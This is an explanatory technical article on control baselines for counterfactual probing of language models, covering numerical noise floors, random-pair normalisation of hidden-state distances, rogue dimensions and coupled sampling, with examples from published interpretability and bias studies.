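# Null and surface baselines for counterfactual probing of language models

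## What counterfactual probing measures and why it needs controls

Counterfactual probing studies how a language model represents the content of a sentence. A researcher changes one thing the sentence says, runs the model on both versions, and measures how much its internal vectors or predictions change. For example, the researcher might replace "full" with "empty" in "The glass was full when the guest arrived". Any change in the vectors may reflect the model's sensitivity to whether the glass has anything in it. Researchers use such edits to find the layer at which a network starts to distinguish two concepts, and to look for demographic bias in a model's answers.

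The vectors would have moved anyway, because any two different sentences produce different vectors. Swapping "full" for a synonym moves them, and so does swapping "glass" for "jar". Even two runs on the same sentence can differ slightly because of rounding. A shift of a given size means little until the researcher knows how large a shift each of these would have produced. To find out, the researcher builds sentence pairs that each contain only one kind of change.

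A counterfactual edit is a change to a sentence meant to alter one property of what it says, called the target property, and nothing else. The original and edited sentences form a counterfactual pair. Surface sensitivity is a model's response to changes of wording that leave meaning unchanged. Semantic sensitivity, which most studies are designed to measure, is its response to a change of meaning beyond its response to the accompanying change of wording.

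### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state $h$ into a probability for every possible next token $w$. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write this step as

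$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \text{softmax}(E h + b)_w$$

where $E$ is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, $b$ is a vector of constants, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they sum to 1.

In most text-generating models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. When "empty" replaces "full", the hidden states of "The", "glass" and "was" don't change, and only those of the five tokens from the edit onward can (counting one token per word). When "jar" replaces "glass", seven of the eight can change, so two one-word edits of the same sentence are not automatically comparable.

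A sentence has one hidden state per token, but most distance measures need one vector per sentence. Mean pooling averages the hidden states over all tokens, while last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which here belongs to "arrived". Mean pooling includes the edited word's vector in the average. Because "full" and "empty" have different starting vectors, the two sentences therefore differ even at the input layer, before the model has combined any words. Both sentences end in the same word, so any difference under last-token pooling must have reached that word from the edit through the layers.

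*MindCraft* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token because it gathers information from the whole context and directly conditions the next prediction. In informal trials, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) found that the last token gave similar patterns but a weaker signal. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, they instead averaged the last few tokens or concatenated them, laying their vectors end to end. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on pairs of sentences that share a grammatical pattern but no meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They measured how well near neighbours in one set of sentences matched near neighbours in the other, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match of nearest neighbours. Concatenation gave scores above 0.7 at every layer, while averaging gave lower scores that stayed above 0.4.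 For paraphrases, averaging raised the similarity, plausibly because it discards word order, which paraphrases change. A study therefore has to use the same pooling for its controls as for its counterfactual pairs.

### Distance, direction and output

The commonest measurement is the distance between two hidden states $h$ (original) and $h'$ (edited) at the same layer. Two formulas dominate:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert} \qquad\qquad d(h, h') = \lVert h' - h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)^2}$$

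Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle, and studies often report $1 - \cos$ as a distance. Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the two measures can disagree about which vector is closer to a given one. For example, (6, 8) is closer than (4, 3) to the vector (3, 4) by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.96), but farther by Euclidean distance (5 versus about 1.4).

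*MindCraft* uses the cosine in a typical way. Tian and colleagues changed "powerful" to "powerless" in "You are a powerful leader making decisions" and compared the last token's value vectors through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model computes these vectors from the hidden states by a linear map. Similarity stayed high until roughly layer 10, dropped sharply, then settled. For their main analysis, they kept the ten largest components of a transformed version of these vectors and called the first layer where the cosine fell below 0.9 the "branching layer", the point at which the model separates the two concepts.

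To judge whether a cosine below 0.9 is low, we need to compare it with the cosine the same sentence would give with "mighty" in place of "powerful". The paper tests one surface explanation, that branching only reflects how far apart the two words' input vectors are. If so, more distant words should branch earlier. Across six scenarios with a few edited words each, the correlation between distance and branching point was weak (Pearson's r of −0.218, p = 0.255), although it reached −0.836 in one scenario. This is some evidence against the simplest lexical account. But the edits, such as "diabetes" to "hypertension" or "March" to "July", change what the sentence means, so the correlation cannot show where a meaning-preserving swap would branch.

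The difference vector, $\delta = h' - h$, keeps the direction of the change, which distance discards. If a model encodes fullness along one direction, then changing "full" to "empty" should produce roughly parallel difference vectors in sentences about glasses, baths and fuel tanks, much as "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman" in older word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset. They cite GloVe, a set of word vectors that reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test but fell below 30% on a larger one. They also note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so finding that two concepts are orthogonal is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

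The third quantity is the change in the output distribution. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the model's probabilities over the possible answers or next tokens before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The KL divergence is asymmetric and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, keeps it between 0 and 1. Many studies report only the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's top answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that the flip rate misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, no answer flips, but the KL divergence is about 0.05 with natural logarithms.

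Because the output is a fixed function of the final hidden state, two inputs with the same final hidden state must give the same next-token probabilities. But hidden states can differ with almost no effect on the output, especially in middle layers, so a distance between them is not enough to conclude that the model uses the difference.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has three meanings in the literature. Here it means an edited sentence pair, as in the glass example, unless otherwise noted.

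Linguists use "counterfactual" for a kind of conditional sentence whose premise is false, such as "If cats were vegetarians". Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether models could follow such a premise by comparing the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" after "Families would feed cats with". GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" and its equivalents in 71.3% of a large synthetic set. The mere presence of "vegetarians" might have caused this preference, so the researchers added a condition that kept the premise but began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" and its equivalents dropped to 28.0%. The preference of RoBERTa, an older model, fell only from 61.4% to 57.3%, which suggests that it was mostly responding to the word "vegetarians". These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak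 evidence about current ones, but the added condition shows how a control can separate a word's effect from the effect of the sentence's meaning.

In interpretability research, a counterfactual is often an intervention on a model's hidden states that leaves the text unchanged. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property such as part of speech from a word's vector and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the encoded value instead of erasing it, so that linear classifiers trained on the original vectors assign the altered vector to a chosen class. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) links this usage to the first one by finding the text that corresponds to an altered vector.

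Ravfogel and colleagues object that much of this work uses "counterfactual" loosely. In Judea Pearl's scheme of causal reasoning, an intervention changes a variable and produces new outcomes, whereas a counterfactual is what a particular past outcome would have been under the change, with the same background randomness. The distinction matters for text that a model samples at random, because a true counterfactual must reuse the same random draws. It mostly disappears for hidden states, because the model computes them from the text without sampling, which leaves no randomness to hold fixed apart from numerical noise.

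### One sentence and its comparisons

The table pairs the original, "The glass was full when the guest arrived", with a counterfactual edit and with four controls.

| Comparison | Second sentence | What stays fixed | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical pair | The glass was full when the guest arrived | The whole text | Only numerical noise between two runs |
| Counterfactual pair | The glass was **empty** when the guest arrived | Every other word, word order, the object described | Whether the glass is full (the target property); also the word, its frequency and possibly its token count |
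| Lexical substitution | The glass was **filled** when the guest arrived | Every other word, word order and, roughly, the state of the glass | The word, its frequency, possibly its token count |
| Same-template non-counterfactual | The **jar** was full when the guest arrived | The sentence frame, the word "full", the fact that the container is full | Which container it is; the position of the edit |
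| Random pair | Two senators opposed the new tax on steel | Language and number of words | Topic, nearly all the words, structure, meaning |

The lexical substitution edits the same position as the counterfactual edit and is meant to preserve the meaning, though it does not entirely do so. "The glass was filled when the guest arrived" can describe a state or mean that someone poured the drink as the guest walked in. The same-template sentence changes the meaning, since a jar is a different object, but keeps the target property the same, so it separates sensitivity to fullness from sensitivity to any change in what the sentence describes. Its edit also comes two words earlier, so it can affect more tokens under mean pooling.

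### Every edit is a compound treatment

A researcher who replaces "full" with "empty" in a sentence about a glass wants to change only the state of the glass. But the edit unavoidably changes the word too, and the new word has a different spelling, a different frequency in the training data, and different words that usually appear near it. The edit may also change the number of tokens, which shifts the position of every later word and changes how many terms a mean-pooled vector averages over. The model's response reflects all of these changes together.

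Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) describes a trial that assigns people to ride a bicycle 30 miles a week and records who loses weight. Unknown to the researcher, some ride on hills and others on the flat. Some people would lose weight only on the hills and others only on the flat, so the effect of cycling has no single value and depends on which version each person got. The assumption that such versions make no difference to the outcome is called treatment variation irrelevance. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) lists a closely related requirement as its first condition for drawing causal conclusions from observational data. The treatments being compared must be well-defined interventions that match the versions in the data. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*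 (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also treats the absence of hidden versions of a treatment as part of the consistency assumption.

Yang and colleagues apply this to prompts. A medical vignette can convey a patient's gender through pronouns, a noun or an explicit label, and each is a different version of the same treatment. The edit is well defined as a replacement of tokens, but its effect on how the model processes the prompt is not, because lexical features, syntactic dependencies and token statistics change along with the attribute. On medical exam questions, paraphrasing one sentence flipped a model's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did. Their experiments concern outputs, but the argument also applies to hidden states, which the model computes from the same edited text.

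In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl argues that the consistency rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration when versions of a treatment have side effects. Others treat the rule as an assumption that excludes such side effects. The disagreement matters little for probing, because on either view the effect of replacing the token "full" with the token "empty" is well defined and is a different quantity from the effect of the glass being empty.

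Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the causal-inference literature. One is to narrow the intervention until its versions no longer matter. In the glass example, an experimenter could claim only to measure the effect of replacing "full" with "empty" in this exact frame, which is safe but not very interesting. Schwartz and colleagues describe the same tension in epidemiology, where defining the exposure more narrowly makes the effect more precise but harder to generalise. Another remedy is to vary the wording ("empty", "drained", "with nothing in it") and show that the effect is stable. This is stronger evidence, but it takes more material, and versions that share a surface feature, such as an association with "nothing", will also share that feature's effect.

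The remaining remedy is to find conditions under which an average effect over the versions can still be interpreted. Yang and colleagues pursue a form of this remedy by testing whether the targeted edit produces a larger change than edits that should not matter. Their result is an average over the wordings in the study, and they state explicitly that it is not the effect of the underlying variable.

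What such a comparison can establish depends on which parts of the bundle the control reproduces. "Filled" changes the word but not the fullness, while "jar" changes the content at a different position from the original edit. Since no single control reproduces everything except the target property, a careful design uses several and states the purpose of each. *Before the Choice* (2026) does this for small decision problems written as rules. Each problem has a base version and a counterfactual version in which the best action changes, and both go through the same seven transformations, giving 16 texts per problem. Renaming the identifiers tests generalisation to new names. Swapping the action letters controls for a preference for A or B, and shuffling the rules controls for dependence on their order. Another transformation alters the branch that the best action does not take, which changes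 the content but not the correct choice.

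## Identical pairs: measuring the noise floor

The two runs of an identical pair should give equal hidden states, and often they match bit for bit. When they don't, the size of the difference is the noise floor. If a counterfactual edit changes the hidden states by no more than that, the change is no evidence that the model responded to the edit.

### Where a non-zero difference comes from

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives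 1, because each is less than half the gap and the result rounds back down. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer. A hidden state depends on many long sums, and each layer starts from the rounded results of the layer before.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes of order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). If so, even an exact repeat could give a non-zero difference. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise equal results every time. It also points out that a typical forward pass, one run of a text through the layers, contains no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. It argues that the order changes with the size of the batch, the group of texts processed together, because the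 software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware, so their data fit this explanation too.

Running the same sentence twice on the same machine, with the same software and the same batch, should therefore give a difference of exactly zero. The difference can become nonzero if the batch size changes, or if the serving software processes a long text in pieces or reuses stored results for an opening it has already seen. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 80 stored tokens followed by 48 new ones. Handled separately in blocks of 32, they fill five blocks, whereas the same 128 tokens handled together fill four, so the sums are grouped differently. This can affect counterfactual pairs because they share an opening. After processing "The glass was full", the software may reuse its results for "The glass was" when it processes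 "The glass was empty". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists sequence packing, which joins several texts into one long input, as a cause.

Padding is another cause. Software usually adds filler tokens to the shorter sentences in a batch so that all have equal length. If the attention mask and position numbers correctly exclude the filler, padding changes only the rounding. Otherwise, the model computes something different, and the error can be much larger than rounding. An edit that lengthens the longest sentence in a batch changes the padding of all the others.

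Sampling, the random choice of each next token, affects results only when a researcher measures generated answers or the hidden states of generated tokens. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

### How large the noise is

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the default.

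Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, over 90% of answers to a set of maths problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The standard deviation of that model's accuracy on AIME'24, a competition with only 30 problems, was 9.15 percentage points (fewer than three answers) in BF16 and zero in FP32. On the larger maths set, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

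These numbers probably overstate the noise in a probing study, because one changed token alters everything the model generates after it, whereas a probing study uses fixed text. A more relevant example from the same paper compares two BF16 runs at the point where they diverged, when their preceding text was still identical. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.002, far below the 0.05 for a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, yet the top answer changed. The two answers were nearly tied, which is when such changes happen most easily. Neither study measured hidden states layer by layer, so a probing study needs to measure its own noise floor.

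Running the model in FP32 is the simplest way to lower the noise floor. Yuan and colleagues say it takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. They also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. Most probing studies run short sentences through the model once each, so full FP32 is often practical for them.

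### Running the control

1. Run the whole script twice with the same batches and compare the raw vectors number by number. The largest difference should be exactly zero. If it isn't, something random is still switched on, such as dropout (the random zeroing of values during training), or the software is using a nondeterministic operation.
2. Repeat every sentence under the conditions that separate the two members of a counterfactual pair. If the main experiment puts originals in one batch and edits in another, put the repeats in separate batches too, with the same batch sizes, padding and precision as in the main experiment. Two copies in the same batch usually go through the same sums, so they would understate the noise.
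3. For each layer, pooling method and metric, record the whole distribution of differences, including a high percentile such as the 99th. Rounding errors can build up through the layers, so the floor at layer 2 is no guide to the floor at layer 30.
4. Treat any unexpectedly large value as a bug report. Rerunning in FP32 helps to find the cause, because rounding noise should shrink by several orders of magnitude, while a wrong mask or position number will produce an error of about the same size.

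Computing the metric also adds rounding error. Just below 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a cosine similarity of 0.999 computed in BF16 rounds to 1. Converting the vectors to FP32 before computing the cosine avoids this, although even equal vectors will still show tiny deviations from 1.

In most text-generating models, the hidden states for the words before the edit should match across the two versions of the text, apart from rounding, so these words serve as a small identical pair. A large difference there usually means that the script misaligned the tokens or mishandled the padding. A difference of exactly zero can also mislead, if the software returned the saved result of the first run instead of running the model again.

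### Sampling noise in the answers

When a study measures sampled answers, the noise floor is the variation among repeated answers to one unchanged prompt. Yang and colleagues measured it for MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient cases with three yes-or-no triage questions each. They edited the cases in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or rewriting the case in uncertain or in colourful language. The four edits, three questions and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) made 24 combinations.

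For each of 100 cases, they drew 10 answers to the original prompt and 10 to the edited one, at temperature 0.7. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers and averaged it over the cases. To see how large this average would be from sampling alone, they pooled each case's 20 answers, randomly split them into two groups of 10, and recomputed the average. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the edit had no effect, the original average should be similar to those from the random splits.

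In 14 of the 24 combinations, the shift exceeded sampling noise. The uncertain and colourful rewrites produced such shifts on every question for both models. Swapping gender did so on two of the three questions for the larger model and on none for the smaller, while removing gender never did. The difference between the models on gender swaps is partly due to their noise floors. On one question, the swap moved the two models' answers by almost the same amount (0.0201 and 0.0192), but the larger model's noise was less than half the smaller one's, so only its shift was significant. The noise floor therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

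Yang and colleagues then checked the 14 combinations against their paraphrase baseline, which compares each edit with a harmless rewording of similar size. Only two passed, both colourful rewrites on the smaller model. The other 12 were real responses to the changed text, but the test could not distinguish them from responses to a rewording. Identical pairs rule out rounding and sampling as explanations for an effect, but not sensitivity to wording, because their wording never changes.

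The drop from 14 to 2 may exaggerate the difference between the two controls. The noise test used sampled answers, whereas the paraphrase tests used probabilities from a single forward pass or majority votes over three samples. The paraphrase tests were also stricter, because an edit had to produce a larger change on average than the paraphrase did, not just a detectable one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both differences but don't try to separate their effects.

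### Reusing the same random draws

Coupled sampling removes sampling noise by giving both members of a pair the same luck. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of drawing a token at random with the probabilities that the model assigns. At each step $i$, the sampler adds a random number $u_{i,t}$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of every token $t$, and picks the token with the highest total:

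$$t_i = \arg\max_{t} \left[ \log p_i(t) + u_{i,t} \right]$$

All the randomness is in $u$, so if the original and edited prompts use the same values of $u$, their outputs can differ only if the probabilities differ.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to the original prompt and 0.7 to the edited one. With independent draws, the two answers disagree 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). Two independent answers to the original prompt disagree 48% of the time, so the edited pair has a lower flip rate than the identical pair, even though the edit changed the model's probabilities. With shared draws, the identical pair never disagrees and the edited pair disagrees 10% of the time, which is exactly the change in probability.

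The average share of "yes" answers rises by 0.1 either way, because coupling changes only how the answers pair up. But it can make that rise much easier to detect. For a fixed pair of prompts with scores $R$ and $R'$,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{indep}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(R, R')$$

so coupling reduces the variance whenever shared draws make the two scores rise and fall together. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used this to compare different models on the same prompts and needed up to 75% fewer samples. The saving for one model on two prompts could be larger or smaller, depending on how similar the two sets of probabilities are.

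For two separate prompts, restarting the random number generator from the same seed is usually enough to give both the same draws. If the edit falls inside text that the model has already generated, however, the draws fall out of step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by saving the generator's state at every token. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about "Captain Lyra", changed the name to "Maeve" in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same draws. The next sentence came out word for word the same, but then the stories diverged. Lyra loses her crew and family, while Maeve wishes her lost love back to life. Since the draws were the same, the new name must have caused the difference, apart from any effect of rounding. Sharing the draws removes sampling noise, but it doesn't show whether the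 model responded to something the name conveys or merely to a different string of letters.

If the original text came from elsewhere, there are no saved draws to reuse, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample values of $u$ under which the model would have produced the observed tokens. They applied this to changes in the model rather than in the prompt. After they edited GPT2-XL's stored knowledge to place the Louvre in Rome, regenerated continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles a reference.

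With all these methods, the coupled flip rate depends partly on the choice of sampler, because two samplers can produce the same probabilities but pair the outputs differently. When the answer is a single token, reading the probabilities directly is simpler than sampling. Coupling is most useful for longer outputs, such as written-out reasoning, where computing the probability of every possible answer is impractical.

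### A fixed prefix is not a repeat

Some studies add an irrelevant sentence before the original input and treat the result as almost the same input. Yang and colleagues did this with Q-Pain, a set of 50 patient descriptions used to test for racial bias in pain treatment. They prepended "This patient record has been reviewed." and measured the probability that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, would deny treatment. The prefix changed that probability significantly for all eight demographic groups, even after correction for multiple tests. By the same standard, only 5 of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant.

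The prefix gives every later token new text to draw on and moves it to a new position, so the change is a response to input, not noise. (A study of hidden states should leave the prefix's own tokens out of a mean-pooled vector.) All eight results were significant, but the effect may have been small. The same sentence preceded every description, and a paired test would detect even a slight shift in probability if it was consistently in one direction.

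A prefix can still be a useful baseline, and some effects exceed it. When Yang and colleagues swapped gender in short biographies and had two Qwen3 models predict the person's occupation, the predicted probabilities changed more than they did after a prefix was added (p < 0.001 for both models). But a prefix may differ from an edit in length or position, and this can change the result. In a further Q-Pain analysis, GPT-2 Large seemed to deny treatment more readily to Asian than to white patients when the prefix was the baseline (p < 0.001). The difference was no longer significant when the baseline was a paraphrase matched to the number of tokens in the race swap (p = 0.427).

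## Random pairs: setting the scale for distances and directions

Identical pairs give the bottom of the scale. To judge whether a distance is large, a researcher also needs random pairs, which measure how far apart the model places two sentences with no intended relation.

### Why a cosine of 0.95 means nothing alone

In most language models, unrelated text has a cosine similarity well above 0, so a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that two texts are almost the same. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. This tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, even for unrelated words and sentences, is called anisotropy.

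Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector depends on its context, and used the average cosine between the vectors of one word in different sentences. Suppose that average is 0.95. If random words average 0, context barely matters. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word are less alike than two random words, so context matters a great deal. The correction was to subtract the random average, computed separately for each layer $\ell$:

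$$\text{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\cos(f_\ell(x), f_\ell(y))\right]$$

Here $\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w)$ is the average cosine for the word $w$, and $f_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state of a randomly chosen word $x$. Ethayarajh estimated the second term from 1,000 random words. The random-pair baseline in probing comes from this subtraction, which can change a conclusion. In GPT-2, for example, words from the same sentence were no more similar to each other than random words.

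Even after subtraction, scores from different layers have different ranges. At a layer where random words average 0.99, the corrected score can't exceed 0.01, while at a layer where they average 0.6, it can reach 0.4.

### A few very large dimensions

A handful of dimensions can cause most of a vector space's anisotropy. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, in which dimension $i$ contributes $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a model from 2019, one dimension out of 768 supplied at least 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, the largest dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dimensions "rogue dimensions".

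For example, if two vectors both have 100 as their first entry, and their remaining entries form perpendicular vectors of length 10, their cosine is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Without the first entry, it is 0. A large entry does less damage if it has the same value in every sentence's vector. It still pushes all cosines towards 1, but the differences between them come from the other dimensions, and it cancels out of Euclidean distance.

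A large entry that varies from token to token is worse, because the measure then mostly tracks that one entry. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. They also set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. The dimensions that dominated the cosine correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so an edit that adds a token or a comma may move the cosine more than one that reverses the meaning.

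Their remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. In a probing study, the means and standard deviations should come from a separate sample of text, and every control should be standardised in the same way as the counterfactual pairs.

Newer models have a related problem, massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large values are mainly at the first token position, and excluding that position cut the share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B,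 the share stayed at 99.7% after the same exclusion. Researchers who use mean pooling should drop the first token, then check how much of the variance a single direction still accounts for.

Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B. These networks learn to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of directions, and theirs reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A distance that mostly tracks that direction can miss just as much of the variation outside it. Removing the direction from every hidden state before computing distances is an easy check, but the direction may carry something the model uses, so it is best to report distances both with and without it.

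### The normalised distance

Dividing by the random-pair distance solves the problem of ranges that subtraction leaves open. With $D$ for the mean distance over a set of pairs at one layer, the normalised distance is

$$D_{\text{norm}} = \frac{D_{\text{counterfactual}} - D_{\text{identical}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{identical}}}$$

It is 0 when the edit moves the hidden state no more than a repeat does, and 1 when the edited sentence is as far from the original as an unrelated one. Here is an invented example, with $1 - \cos$ as the distance:

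| Quantity | Layer 10 | Layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical pairs | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Counterfactual pairs | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Random pairs | 0.400 | 0.060 |
| Normalised distance | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The raw distance is about four times larger at layer 10, where the cosine for counterfactual pairs is 0.95, than at layer 25. Relative to random pairs, however, the edit has a larger effect at layer 25.

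The formula uses means because averaging a separate ratio for each pair would let a few very small denominators dominate the result. If $D_{\text{random}}$ is close to $D_{\text{identical}}$, the score is unstable and not worth reporting, because the measure can't separate even unrelated sentences at that layer.

Scores from different distance measures are not comparable. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2(1 - \cos)$. Converting the layer 25 distances from cosine to Euclidean gives 0.02, 0.155 and 0.346, and changes the normalised distance from 0.20 to 0.41 for the same hidden states.

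The choice of random pairs can change the score just as much. Suppose the study's sentences are eight words long, but the random pairs come from an encyclopedia, with sentences of 5 to 50 words on many subjects. If this variety raises $D_{\text{random}}$ at layer 25 from 0.06 to 0.12, the normalised distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If instead all the random sentences are about glasses and $D_{\text{random}}$ is 0.03, the normalised distance rises to 0.40. The model's response to the edit is the same in all three cases. Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because a model that separates topics more sharply will have a larger $D_{\text{random}}$ and so a lower score for the same response.

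### Three ways of drawing random pairs

The simplest method is to draw two sentences independently from a large body of text. The null hypothesis is then that a sentence is as far from its own edit as from a randomly drawn sentence. However, the pairs differ in length, topic and style all at once.

Matching on length narrows the hypothesis to the claim that a sentence is as far from its edit as from an unrelated sentence with the same number of tokens. The unrelated sentence can still differ in topic. The match should use tokens rather than words because pooling works on tokens.

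A researcher can also re-pair the study's own sentences at random, for example by pairing "The glass was full when the guest arrived" with the edited version of a sentence about a fuel tank. The null hypothesis is that an original is no closer to its own edit than to the edit of another sentence. The re-paired set contains the same sentences as the real one, so it has the same overall mix of lengths, topics and vocabulary. To run a permutation test, the researcher reshuffles the edits $N$ times and counts the number of shuffles, $k$, whose mean distance is at least as small as that of the real pairs. The p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$.

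If the study uses only a few sentence frames, many re-paired sentences will share a frame, which shrinks $D_{\text{random}}$. Re-paired sentences also still differ in the target property, because each pair runs from "full" to "empty" like the real pairs. To get a scale that doesn't include the target property, the researcher can pair originals with other originals.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) applies the same idea to words in a comparison between models. It pools all the words from six context templates and reassigns them to positions at random. This keeps the tokens but removes the grammar and meaning of the context, so the null hypothesis is that only the presence of those words matters.

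For most studies, re-paired sentences are better for significance tests, and a fixed pool of length-matched sentences is better for normalising scores. The fixed pool makes scores comparable across edits and datasets, provided the datasets' sentences are similar in length.

### Directions and random word pairs

Difference vectors can point in a consistent direction even when their lengths are unremarkable, so directions need a separate test. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) used one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* for pairs of single words, such as "king" and "queen". Their word vectors are the rows of $E$, the output matrix that gives the next-word probabilities, not hidden states.

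One study tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For every pair, it subtracted one word's vector from the other's and projected the difference onto the concept's direction, which it estimated by averaging the differences of all the *other* pairs for that concept. For comparison, it also projected the difference within each of 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction substantially better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

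Leaving each pair out of its own average matters because including it inflates its cosine with that average, especially in small sets. Suppose a concept has $n$ pairs whose difference vectors are unrelated, and so roughly at right angles. If the average includes every pair, each pair's cosine with it is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for the concept with 4 pairs and 0.13 for the one with 63. The random word pairs are not in the average, so their cosine with it would be about 0, and the concept's unrelated pairs would look well aligned by comparison.

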